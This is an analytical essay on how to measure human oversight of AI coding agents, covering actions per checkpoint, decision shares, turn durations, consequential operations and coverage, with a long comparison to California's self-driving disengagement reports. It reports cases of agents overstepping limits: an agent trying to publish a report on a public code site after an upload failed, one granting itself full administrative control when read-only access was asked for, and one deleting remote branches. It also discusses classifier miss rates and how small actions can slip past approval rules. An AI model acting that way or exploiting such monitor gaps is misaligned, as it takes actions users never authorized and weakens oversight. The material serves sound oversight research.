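Even with the same definitions and the same kind of work, the number of tool calls depends on how an agent carries out a task. Suppose a user approves a plan to delete 50 old files. One agent deletes each file with a separate tool call, while another deletes them all with a single command. Counting tool calls gives 50 actions per checkpoint for the first agent and 1 for the second, even though both carried out the same plan with the same result.

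Requiring the user to approve every command hides the difference, because both agents then have one action per checkpoint (leaving the plan aside). But the user whose agent edits one file at a time can stop it after the third file, while the user whose agent runs a single script has only one chance to notice that the command is wrong. As agents learn to pack more work into each script, actions per checkpoint can fall even though each checkpoint covers more work.

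Anthropic's study of expertise shows how much the choice of unit matters in real use. Claude rated each user's knowledge of the task from novice to expert. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a typical novice prompt. Experts therefore delegated 2.4 times as much as novices when measured by actions, but more than five times as much when measured by words.

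Much of the difference in actions also reflects what experts work on. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model, each step up the five-level scale came with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to about 41%, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

### Counting decisions instead

One alternative is to count decisions. Choosing which 50 files to delete is one decision, however many commands carry it out.

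In the same study, a classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It also separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

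As expected, Claude took more actions per turn when it made a larger share of the decisions. It took about eight where users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Combining the two percentages requires knowing how many decisions each group contains. If a session had ten planning and ten execution decisions, the user would have made nine of the 20, or 45%. With ten planning and 40 execution decisions, the user would have made 15 of the 50, or 30%.

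A decision share measures control rather than checkpoints. A user could settle every planning question in the opening message and accept whatever came back, and the session would score 100% on planning with no checkpoint before the end. The measure also relies on a model to judge which decisions are meaningful and who made them. If Claude proposes a plan and the user says "fine", the model could reasonably credit the decision to either one. The model's judgments are also hard to check because, as Anthropic acknowledges, some sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

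Counting decisions is better for determining who directs the work, because splitting one command into 50 doesn't change who made the decisions. Researchers still need to count actions to measure how far an agent can go before someone could stop it.

### Why a falling intervention count is ambiguous

Suppose a session contains F faults that the user would want to correct, and the user notices and corrects each with probability p. The expected number of interventions is then F × p. A fall in that product doesn't reveal which factor changed. The table uses Anthropic's 5.4 and 3.3 with invented values for the rest:

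| Situation | Faults | Chance of correcting each | Interventions | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 | 60% | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Better agent or easier work | 5.5 | 60% | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Less attentive user | 9 | 37% | 3.3 | 5.7 |

The intervention count is identical in the last two rows, but the less attentive user misses more than twice as many faults.

Anthropic favors the explanation that its own staff intervened less because the agent improved. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled while interventions fell. This supports the explanation, but Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and it could easily have counted a task as a success when nobody had noticed a fault. The success rate also covers only the hardest category of task. Staff also had four more months of practice, so they may have written clearer instructions that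 left less to correct.

One reason to take the third row seriously is that, in Anthropic's 2025 interviews with 53 engineers and researchers, some worried that delegating to Claude would make them lose the coding skills they need to supervise it. If that happened, p could fall even among people trying to pay attention.

A company could separate these explanations by having a second person examine a random sample of runs in which nobody intervened. The low count would reflect good work if the reviewer found few faults, and missed faults if the reviewer found many.

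### California's disengagement reports

Actions per intervention resembles miles per disengagement, a ratio California collected for self-driving cars for more than a decade. From 2014, companies testing these cars on public roads had to report the miles driven in autonomous mode and the number of disengagements. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology failed or safety required it, for instance when the test driver had to take over.

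Claims Journal (2020) reported that in 2019 Waymo drove 13,219 miles per disengagement, Cruise 12,221, Zoox about 1,700 and Apple 118. The differences don't reflect the technology alone, because the companies tested in different conditions. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while several competitors also drove in suburbs or on freeways, where people usually need to intervene less.

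The disengagements weren't alike either. Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of caution or as a courtesy to other motorists, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses "disengagement" for any exit from autonomous mode and notes that the state's definition is narrower. Yet the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains why the agency dropped the reports, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, although the rule's text was narrower.

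Small samples were also a problem. Tesla reported one 12-mile trip in 2019, with no disengagements. A car that needed takeovers at random, once every four miles on average, would still complete such a trip without one about 5% of the time.

Publishing the ratio also gave companies a reason to improve it without improving the car. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that test drivers felt pressure not to take over. Kyle Vogt of Cruise argued that companies chose easier places to test. A software team judged on interventions per session would be similarly tempted to click "allow" or assign the agent easier work.

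Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved, to one per 11,017 miles. A year later, with an even better figure, it said that the disengagement rate gave no relevant insight into what its cars could do. This criticism is more credible because Waymo ranked first on the metric. Still, the disengagement reports were the only standardized public measure in the country at the time, and the transportation lawyer Jim McPherson called some of the industry's objections disingenuous because companies weren't adequately explaining their disengagements.

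*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarizes an earlier analysis that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. Some of the other 177 takeovers may have prevented crashes that would otherwise have been counted. To identify such cases, Waymo's 2020 study simulated what would have happened if the operator hadn't taken over, and reported the cases that ended in contact. An agent developer could similarly resume an interrupted run in an isolated copy of the system and check whether the agent would have caused damage.

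California replaced the rule on April 28, 2026. Companies no longer have to file disengagement reports, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). They must instead report takeovers after system failures, driverless cars stuck in traffic lanes, hard braking and total miles. Most of these requirements also apply to commercial services, which the disengagement reports never covered. Some provisions take effect later, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

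The DMV made the change partly because companies asked for it, and it reasoned that routine and precautionary takeovers had obscured the serious ones. Separating them should make the count easier to interpret, but it discards some useful cases. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be counting only interventions that follow a malfunction. That count might omit a user who stops a smoothly running agent just before it deletes the wrong folder.

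## Measuring the time between human inputs

Time looks like a simpler unit than tool calls, because a minute is equally long in every product. But one piece of agent work can take four different amounts of time, depending on the clock. In an invented example, a programmer gives an agent a job that would take a skilled person two hours. The agent works for 12 minutes and presents a plan. The programmer is in a meeting and approves the plan 25 minutes later, after two minutes of reading. The agent works for another 18 minutes, and the programmer then spends five minutes reviewing the diff. With two checkpoints (C = 2), the densities are:

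| Clock | What it measures | Time | Density | Checkpoints per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Everything from the request to the end of the review | 60 min | C / wall-clock time | 2 |
| Working time | Only the time the agent is active | 30 min | C / working time | 4 |
| Task time | What a skilled person would need for the same job | 120 min | C / task time | 1 |
| Attention time | What the programmer spends looking at the work | 7 min | C / attention time | 17 |

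Wall-clock density suits harm that continues even when the agent is idle. Working time leaves out meetings and nights, so it is better for comparing runs of the same agent. Task time shows how much work, in human terms, each checkpoint covers, and it doesn't change when a model gets faster. A high density per hour of attention is a bad sign, because it means the person spent little time on each checkpoint. The programmer above gave each checkpoint 3.5 minutes on average, while someone who clicks through 40 permission prompts at three seconds each has 1,200 checkpoints per hour of attention.

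A log with timestamps can supply wall time and active time. For instance, jellyfishresearch counts wall minutes from the start of a turn to its end, and active minutes as those in which the program sent at least one signal. Task time has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on who does the task. For issues in their own organization's code, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's regular maintainers.

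Attention is the hardest to measure because logs show when a person types, but not whether they are watching. SyFI's *TraceLab*, a University of Washington data set of coding-agent logs, counts all the time before a user's next message as human thinking, even if the user left the session open overnight. By that definition, human thinking takes up 91.6% of session time. Capping each wait at one hour lowers the share to 64.3%.

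jellyfishresearch instead measures supervision, the share of a turn in which a person is actively involved. It finds supervision of 30% or less in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, but in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. Much of that difference could be arithmetic. One minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn and about 1% of a 94-minute turn, even if the second user watched the screen throughout.

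### How long turns last

Most published figures are turn durations, which fall between the first two clocks. They exclude the wait between turns but include time spent running slow tools and, presumably, the wait for a click when a permission prompt pauses the turn.

In Anthropic's data, the median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It declined somewhat after mid-January, though the newsletter Latent Space describes a rebound with the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

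Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced sharp jumps. It suggests that heavy users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks while the product improved. But the smoothness is weaker evidence than it seems, because users may need weeks to learn what a new model can do. jellyfishresearch saw a similar pattern with Opus 4.7. The longest turns were at first shorter than with Opus 4.6, then spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90. The range for Opus 4.6 was 70 to 100 minutes, so Opus 4.7 seems to have brought little lasting increase, although jellyfishresearch says it brought one.

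Anthropic notes that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which could have changed the mix of work and contributed to the decline. People returning from the holidays may also have switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. The growth in users could explain the stable median, since new users keep arriving and give the agent less freedom. Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Faster models and parallel subagents shorten turns, harder tasks lengthen them, and the data show only the net result.

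Others have since released comparable figures. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 13.5 million US sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from one week in June 2026. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) collected logs from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex. The project's website gives figures for a larger version of the data.

| Source | Product | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
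|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code | 45 s | – | – | Under 25, then over 45 min |
| jellyfishresearch | Claude Code | 1 min | – | 27 min | 94 min |
| Liu and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | 63 s | 6.5 min | – | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code, Codex | 38 s | 6.4 min | 44 min | – |
| SyFI | Claude Code, Codex | 26 s | 5.5 min | 37 min | – |

The one-minute median from jellyfishresearch is the lowest value its formula can produce, because the formula adds a minute to the difference between the start and end times. This median is therefore compatible with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

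The finding that a typical turn lasts about a minute or less is fairly reliable, because publishers with different interests all report it. Anthropic sells the product it measures and has a reason to present long unattended turns as progress. jellyfishresearch uses data from customers of Jellyfish, an analytics company with an interest in showing that agent work needs measuring. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs most of the Copilot researchers, but they were looking for ways to run agents more efficiently and had little to gain from long turns. The university group sells no agent, but it studied its own use. The figures for the longest turns differ more, and they come from different months, users and definitions.

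Turn duration can differ from the time between checkpoints. If a user approves every command, a turn contains several checkpoints, so the gaps between them are shorter than the turn. If nobody is watching when a turn ends, the wall-clock gap continues until someone comes back.

### Nine times longer between interruptions

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which Anthropic published in August, reports a much larger change. Across all Claude Code usage, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If an interruption is any point where the agent stops for a person, there are 89% fewer stops per working minute in auto mode.

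The post is marketing for auto mode, and it gives neither the two durations nor a definition of "interruption". Vorwerck attributes the change to sessions pausing less often, so fewer permission prompts probably account for most of it. The figure therefore doesn't mean that agents have become nine times as capable. Multiplying the 45-second median turn by nine would also be a mistake, because a permission prompt pauses a turn without ending it.

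Selection effects may have inflated the figure. The post gives no dates for its data, so some of the auto-mode sessions may have come from people who chose the mode before it became the default, and those people may have had longer jobs.

### Fast models and slow tests

Checkpoints per hour can rise with model speed even when oversight is no closer. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls between two checkpoints, at six seconds each, so the checkpoints are 20 minutes apart. A model 2.5 times as fast makes the same calls in eight minutes. Density rises from 3 to 7.5 checkpoints per hour, but the agent still takes 200 actions in each gap without human review. Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version, according to Anthropic.

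The example assumes that everything speeds up, but a faster model doesn't make a test suite run faster. If each action takes m seconds of model time and w seconds of tool time, and the two don't overlap, then n actions with a model s times as fast take

$$T = n\left(\frac{m}{s} + w\right)$$

Liu and colleagues measured a median of 5.3 seconds for a model call and 0.17 seconds for a tool call in GitHub Copilot. With those values, a model 2.5 times as fast would shorten the time between human inputs by 58%. SyFI's averages are 10.3 seconds of model time and 16.7 seconds of tool time per step, so the same speedup would shorten it by only 23%. Model speed therefore distorts the measure a lot in runs of quick reads and edits, but only a little where builds and tests take up most of the time.

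Model speed also affects trends. If models got faster between October 2025 and January 2026, the number of actions in the longest Claude Code turns probably grew faster than their duration.

Slow tools distort time measurements in the other direction. An agent that edits one file and then runs a 40-minute test suite has a gap of more than 40 minutes but only two tool calls. Zhu and colleagues found that calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of tool time. Among the longest runs that jellyfishresearch examined, one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another ran a check every ten minutes and produced no output. Both agents did very little, but measuring by time makes them appear to have had a great deal of freedom.

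However, waiting isn't always harmless. The 40-minute command might be converting a company's customer database, and a person who checks on it halfway through could still stop it.

Wall-clock gaps grow even longer overnight. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, told Vorwerck about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready by morning. A second agent might start at the same time but stop after an hour to ask a question. If both users returned at 8 a.m., both wall-clock gaps would be ten hours, even though the first agent worked unattended for seven hours and the second for one. Reporting working time and tool calls alongside the wall-clock gap shows this difference.

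### Why METR's time horizon is not a gap

People often confuse the time between checkpoints with METR's time horizon, which measures how difficult a task an AI model can complete. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on software tasks, ran models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time people need for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The formula does not include the agent's running time or any human checks.

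A model's time horizon is not how long it can act autonomously, according to the FAQ in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. An agent eight times as fast as a person would finish a 40-hour task in five hours, and its user could check on it every five minutes or not at all. The horizon is also not a safe interval between checks, because a model fails half the time on tasks of that length.

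The confusion is common. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review said people often misinterpreted METR's original chart. For example, jellyfishresearch takes METR's trend to mean that agents will be able to run for up to four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

Anthropic is more careful but still draws a doubtful conclusion. It compares Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours with a 99.9th percentile turn length of about 42 minutes. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable, yet concludes that together they suggest users give models less freedom than the models can handle. But an agent seven times as fast as a person would need only 43 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours, so the two numbers could describe the same amount of work. The comparison therefore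 doesn't establish that users are holding back, though they may well be.

Another weakness of task time as a unit for density is that doubling it between checkpoints may add a lot of risk of failure in one range and almost none in another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

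### When time is the right unit

Some harm grows while nobody looks, even if the agent does nothing more. Suppose an agent starts a set of servers that cost $30 a minute and then finishes its turn. It has made one tool call, but every hour without a check costs $1,800. A leaked password or a wrong price in an online shop works in a similar way. If the cost grows at a rate r, the wait until the next checkpoint averages W, and the person then needs a time R to fix the problem, the expected cost is

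$$r(W + R)$$

W isn't simply half the mean gap, because a fault that can begin at any moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. With g for the length of a gap, the correct average is

$$W = \frac{\text{mean of } g^2}{2 \times \text{mean of } g}$$

If an hour has nine gaps of one minute and one gap of 51 minutes, the mean gap is six minutes and half of that is three, but W is almost 22 minutes. The servers would therefore cost about $650 before anyone looks, instead of $90. These gaps must be measured in wall-clock time, since the servers cost money overnight too. A blocking checkpoint would stop the agent from starting more servers, but it wouldn't turn off the ones already running.

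Time also matters when a person has to react to an agent that is still working. Suppose a user needs 30 seconds to notice a mistake and press stop. At six seconds per tool call, the agent makes five more calls in that time, while a model 2.5 times as fast makes about 12. The faster model therefore leaves its user less able to stop a bad sequence of actions, even though it has more checkpoints per hour.

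The telemetry gives a rough idea of how quickly people respond once an agent has stopped. In GitHub Copilot, Liu and colleagues found a median wait of 2.9 minutes between the last model call of one turn and the first of the next, with 5% of waits over 75 minutes. In SyFI's data, the median wait for a human message was 1.4 minutes, with 10% over 15 minutes and 1% over 11 hours. These waits include reading and typing time, so someone who gets an alert might respond faster, but they leave out every session that nobody returned to. At this pace, a safeguard that needs an answer within a minute would fail more than half the time. If a minute's delay would make the damage permanent, the agent has to wait for approval before it acts.

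## Counting consequential operations and the share a person decides on

A count of tool calls gives a file search the same weight as a bank transfer, and a count of minutes gives a slow test suite more weight than either. But an agent that opens the wrong file loses only a few seconds, and a programmer can usually undo a bad edit through version control. The run in auth.ts consists entirely of such steps, so its density of 0.6 checkpoints per tool call reflects close supervision of low-risk work. If the agent then deployed the fix to a live website, that sixth call would matter more for oversight than the other five together.

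The alternative is to count only consequential operations, meaning actions that would cause serious or hard-to-undo harm if they were wrong. Whether a tool changes anything is a useful first test, but too crude on its own. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) used a model to sort 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents. About half only read data, and 36% change something. Tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, but most of them support medium-stakes work such as editing files. Some operations that only read data are sensitive. In Anthropic's API data, retrieving patients' medical records had a higher average risk score (4.4 out of 10) than deploying patches to live web applications (3.6).

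### What makes an operation consequential

Researchers and companies use several criteria, and each has blind spots:

| Criterion | Example it counts | Example it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Emailing a customer | An outage that someone reverses after an hour |
| Reach outside the workspace | Posting a report on a public site | Deleting unsaved work in the project folder |
| Privileges used | Giving an account full administrative control | Setting a wrong price with ordinary access |
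| Money or people affected | Paying an invoice | Switching off security logs, which costs nothing until an attack |
| Severity score | Anything above a chosen cutoff | Anything the scorer underrates |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes by reversibility: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change. Because of the last condition, a public message is irreversible even if the agent can delete it. In the paper's draft registry of 536 tools, 62% have no effect and 21% are irreversible. These are shares of the available tools, and an agent may call the tools with no effect far more often than the others.

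Whether someone can undo an action also depends on details that aren't clear from its name. In one set of tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved plain-text draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent, restoring the old copy erased the colleague's work. *POLAR* (2026) scores reversibility from 0 to 1 and gives a lower score if compensating for an action still leaves a loss. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classes drafting a message as fully reversible and sending it as hard to reverse. A checkpoint between drafting and sending is therefore more useful than one before drafting.

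The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. A test of irreversibility alone might have missed that choice, because granting the role would have caused no immediate harm and an administrator could have revoked it.

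To measure effects on people and money, Stein used a US survey that asks employees how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. The scores are coarse because they apply to whole occupations. Medical tools, for example, get the medical profession's scores even though they typically process images and don't authorize prescriptions.

Severity scores can be more specific. On the scale Anthropic used in August 2026, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Measuring coverage requires only the severity scale, because deleting a database is just as consequential when the user asked for it.

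A written list of consequential operations would probably give a more reproducible count than a score. Anthropic's auto mode has more than twenty default rules for what to block, in four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or credentials, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. A company could add its own entries, such as payments, and count every action that matches the list.

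### Operations per checkpoint and coverage

Let K be the number of consequential operations an agent attempts, C the number of checkpoints, and K_d the number of consequential operations on which a person decided before they ran. Two measures follow:

$$\text{consequential operations per checkpoint} = \frac{K}{C} \qquad\qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{K_d}{K}$$

K and K_d include operations that the person refused. Otherwise, refusing a dangerous command could lower coverage.

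The two measures are easy to confuse, but trivial prompts improve only the first. In this invented session, the agent attempts 20 consequential operations:

| | Original session | 40 prompts added for file reads | Six trivial prompts moved to consequential operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Consequential operations decided | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Consequential operations per checkpoint | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
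| Coverage | 20% | 20% | 50% |

The extra prompts make the first measure look five times better, although nobody has reviewed any additional payments or deletions. Coverage more than doubles when six prompts are moved, with no extra clicks for the user.

Waghmare and Sufi found a similar divergence in recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they replayed to see where different rules would have stopped for approval. A rule that asked before every write produced 1,895 prompts across 1,209 harmless runs. It would also have asked before the harmful action in 18 (62%) of 29 other runs where an attack had succeeded and they could trace that action. A second rule, which also considered whether the session had already read data that the agent could now send out, produced 1,904 prompts in the harmless runs, an increase of 0.5%. It would have asked before the harmful action in all 29 attacks, though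 a replay can't show whether a person would have refused.

Coverage also depends on what counts as a decision. Approving a plan should count as deciding on an operation only if the plan describes that operation clearly enough for the person to object. In an incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete a batch of branches on the remote server. The user may have meant only the local copies, so the request wasn't a decision about that deletion. Commands that run because the person earlier clicked "don't ask again" don't count as decided either.

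### Weighting by severity

Plain coverage treats a $5 refund and a $50,000 transfer as equal if both are on the list. A weighted version corrects for this:

$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_i s_i d_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Here s_i is the severity of operation i, and d_i is 1 if a person decided on it before it ran and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a person decides on twelve operations of severity 2 but not on one of severity 8. Coverage is 12/13, or 92%, and coverage weighted by severity is 24/32, or 75%. If each of the small operations could cost $100 and the large one $100,000, coverage weighted by dollars is only about 1%. A ten-point scale compresses differences, so an operation rated 8 may be a thousand times as bad as one rated 2, rather than four times. Dollars, customer records or hours of outage are better weights when someone can estimate them. Otherwise, a report should list the most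 severe operations that no person decided on.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates an action's severity by multiplying the tool's base severity by a factor for the action's size, such as the number of records or the amount of money. The base severity reflects the tool's write access, privileges, data sensitivity and ability to transfer value. The paper caps the result at 1, so beyond some size, a more harmful action doesn't score higher.

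Weights that grow with the size of an action also keep coverage from depending on whether an agent deletes 50 files one at a time or with one script. Without weights, 50 approved deletions and one unapproved payment give 98% coverage, but if one approved script deletes all the files, coverage falls to 50%. Weighted coverage is the same in both cases if the script's severity equals that of the 50 deletions combined.

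### Anthropic's estimates for API traffic

Anthropic's February 2026 study gives a rough idea of how common consequential operations are. Of the nearly one million tool calls in its API sample, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval requirement, made 80% of the calls. A human seemed to be in the loop in some way for 73%.

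A rate of 0.8% still means one irreversible action per 125 tool calls on average. The figure also leaves out reversible actions that would do serious harm before anyone reversed them.

These percentages can't be combined to calculate coverage. The 27% of calls with no visible human involvement outnumber the irreversible calls by more than 30 to one, so people might have been involved in all of the irreversible calls or in none. The 73% is an upper bound and doesn't show that anyone decided on a particular call. The 80% can include safeguards that involve no person. To estimate coverage, Anthropic would have to determine in how many of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls a person decided first.

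In Claude's ratings of the same calls, a risk score of 1 means that an error would have no consequences, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. An agent with low autonomy appears to follow explicit human instructions, while one with high autonomy operates independently. Anthropic didn't define each level, because it wanted Claude to consider things its researchers hadn't anticipated. The scores are therefore better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. Anthropic averaged them over groups of similar actions, including these:

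| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building backdoors that steal access keys, disguised as normal features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, but it scores only 1.7 for risk, so an action can be irreversible without being severe. The averages can also hide individual actions, since a group of trades with a mean of 2.2 could include a few very large ones.

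Claude couldn't distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations and doesn't know whether the trades were executed. Simulated actions inflate the count of risky operations. If evaluations usually run without a person approving each step, they also make oversight of these operations look worse than it is.

### Why most flagged calls can be false alarms

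Rare events are hard to count even with a good labeller. If 80 of 10,000 tool calls are irreversible, the same 0.8%, a labeller that finds 90% of them flags 72. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,920 calls, it adds about 198 false alarms. It then reports about 270 irreversible calls, more than three times the true number, and only about 27% of those are correct.

Coverage calculated from these flags can be far too low or far too high. Suppose people decided on 90% of the truly irreversible calls and 20% of the false alarms. Measured coverage would be about 39%, and a careful company would look negligent. If the two rates were swapped, measured coverage would be about 71%, even though people decided on only 20% of the truly irreversible calls.

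If the labeller finds a share r of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the true share can be recovered from the reported one:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{reported share} - f}{r - f}$$

Anthropic's labeller must have had a false-alarm rate well below 2%, or the reported share would have been about 2% or more. But even small errors matter when the share is this low. If the labeller found 90% of the real cases and had a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the true share behind the reported 0.8% is 0.34%. If it raised no false alarms but found half of the real cases, the true share is 1.6%.

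The auto mode classifier gives some idea of achievable error rates, although it looks for unauthorized actions rather than irreversible ones. At its false alarm rate of 0.4% and miss rate of 17%, the same 10,000 calls would produce about 106 flags, of which 63% would be correct. The miss rate is uncertain because Anthropic's test included only 52 real cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

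A person can check 270 flags by hand and discard the false alarms. Finding the eight missed calls is much harder because they are scattered among about 9,730 unflagged ones. A random sample of 500 unflagged calls would contain 0.4 of them on average.

Human judgment isn't a reliable standard either. Sufi reviewed 148 tools with AI suggestions and agreed with the draft registry's class for only 75, choosing a higher class for 67. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to unclear assumptions, such as whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it. Simpler questions get more consistent answers. When Stein asked 14 people whether tools read, reason or act, they agreed with the model's label 81% of the time.

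### Small steps, context and the choice of criteria

According to *TRACE* (2026), most risks that labellers miss arise from connections between steps, while their false alarms often come from dangerous-sounding words such as "webshell" in harmless contexts. *AgentHazard* (2026) similarly describes steps that look reasonable individually but together lead to unauthorized access or destruction.

Suppose a customer service agent may issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, and it sends 200 refunds of $40 to the same person. The company has lost $8,000, but no single refund was on the list of consequential operations, so K is zero and coverage is undefined. One solution is to define some operations by their totals, such as the total refunded to one customer in a day. Another is to let earlier steps change the class of later ones, as in the replay rule that considered what the session had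 already read. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends testing combined actions at the level of the whole system, because several agents together can have capabilities that none has alone.

Keeping a running total of risk across all actions is a more general solution, but it made results worse in the only direct test. When Zhang and colleagues added such a risk budget to their simulated agents, the share of runs with a seriously harmful error rose from 7.0% to 11.8% with the same amount of computing. Once the budget ran out, the system used its checks on minor actions late in the run. However, the simulation assigns harm to each action separately, so there were no combined harms for a running total to detect.

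The same command can also have very different stakes depending on context. Pushing code to a private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one is a leak, so Anthropic has its classifier check the destination first. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a request to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in one version and an intensive care monitor in the other. A labeller therefore needs to know the state of the system when the action ran, which a log of commands alone doesn't include.

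*AURA-Eval* varies risk in six ways: the intensity of the harm, its scale, the vulnerability of the target, how much other systems depend on it, reversibility and oversight. Including oversight makes sense for an agent that has to decide whether to proceed. When Shang and colleagues removed the review step from scenarios that models had handled safely, 52.3% of the cases became unsafe. A coverage measure, however, has to score severity as if nobody were checking. Otherwise coverage would be circular, because adding an approval prompt would lower an operation's severity and might take it off the list of consequential operations.

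Whoever writes the list of consequential operations also influences the score. Suppose an agent makes 40 payments, all above $100, and a person approves the ten that exceed $1,000. If the company counts payments above $1,000 as consequential, its coverage is 100%. If it counts those above $100, its coverage is 25%. Auto mode users can edit what the classifier treats as trusted, what it blocks and which exceptions it makes. That is sensible in a product, but two companies that each count the operations matching their own rules aren't measuring the same thing.

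The criteria can determine a result even when nobody is trying to look good. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the whole improvement from 18 to 29 attacks came from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data. When they counted these visits as ordinary reads, the figure went back to 18. A company can limit this problem by settling its list before collecting data, publishing the list with K, and reporting coverage at several thresholds.

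### The case for a rough count

Counting every action equally is also a judgment about how much each action matters. Almost any sensible list of consequential operations is more accurate.

The simulation by Zhang and colleagues supports this, even though their system had only noisy estimates of each action's consequences. Giving the strongest checks to the most consequential actions, rather than to those most likely to fail, cut the share of runs with a seriously harmful error from 14.8% to 4.4% with the same amount of computing. It also sent twice as many actions to a person (13.8% rather than 6.9%), so part of the gain came from more human work. The simulation also assumes that human approval removes 96% of failures, far more than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment managed, so its exact percentages are weak evidence about real deployments.

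A labeller that miscounts consequential operations can also still be good at finding them. In the example of 10,000 calls, 73% of the flags are wrong, but the 270 flagged calls include 72 of the 80 irreversible ones. A random sample of 270 calls would include about two irreversible ones. A person who decided only on the flagged calls would review 2.7% of the agent's actions and cover 90% of the irreversible ones.

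## How often a checkpoint catches a bad action

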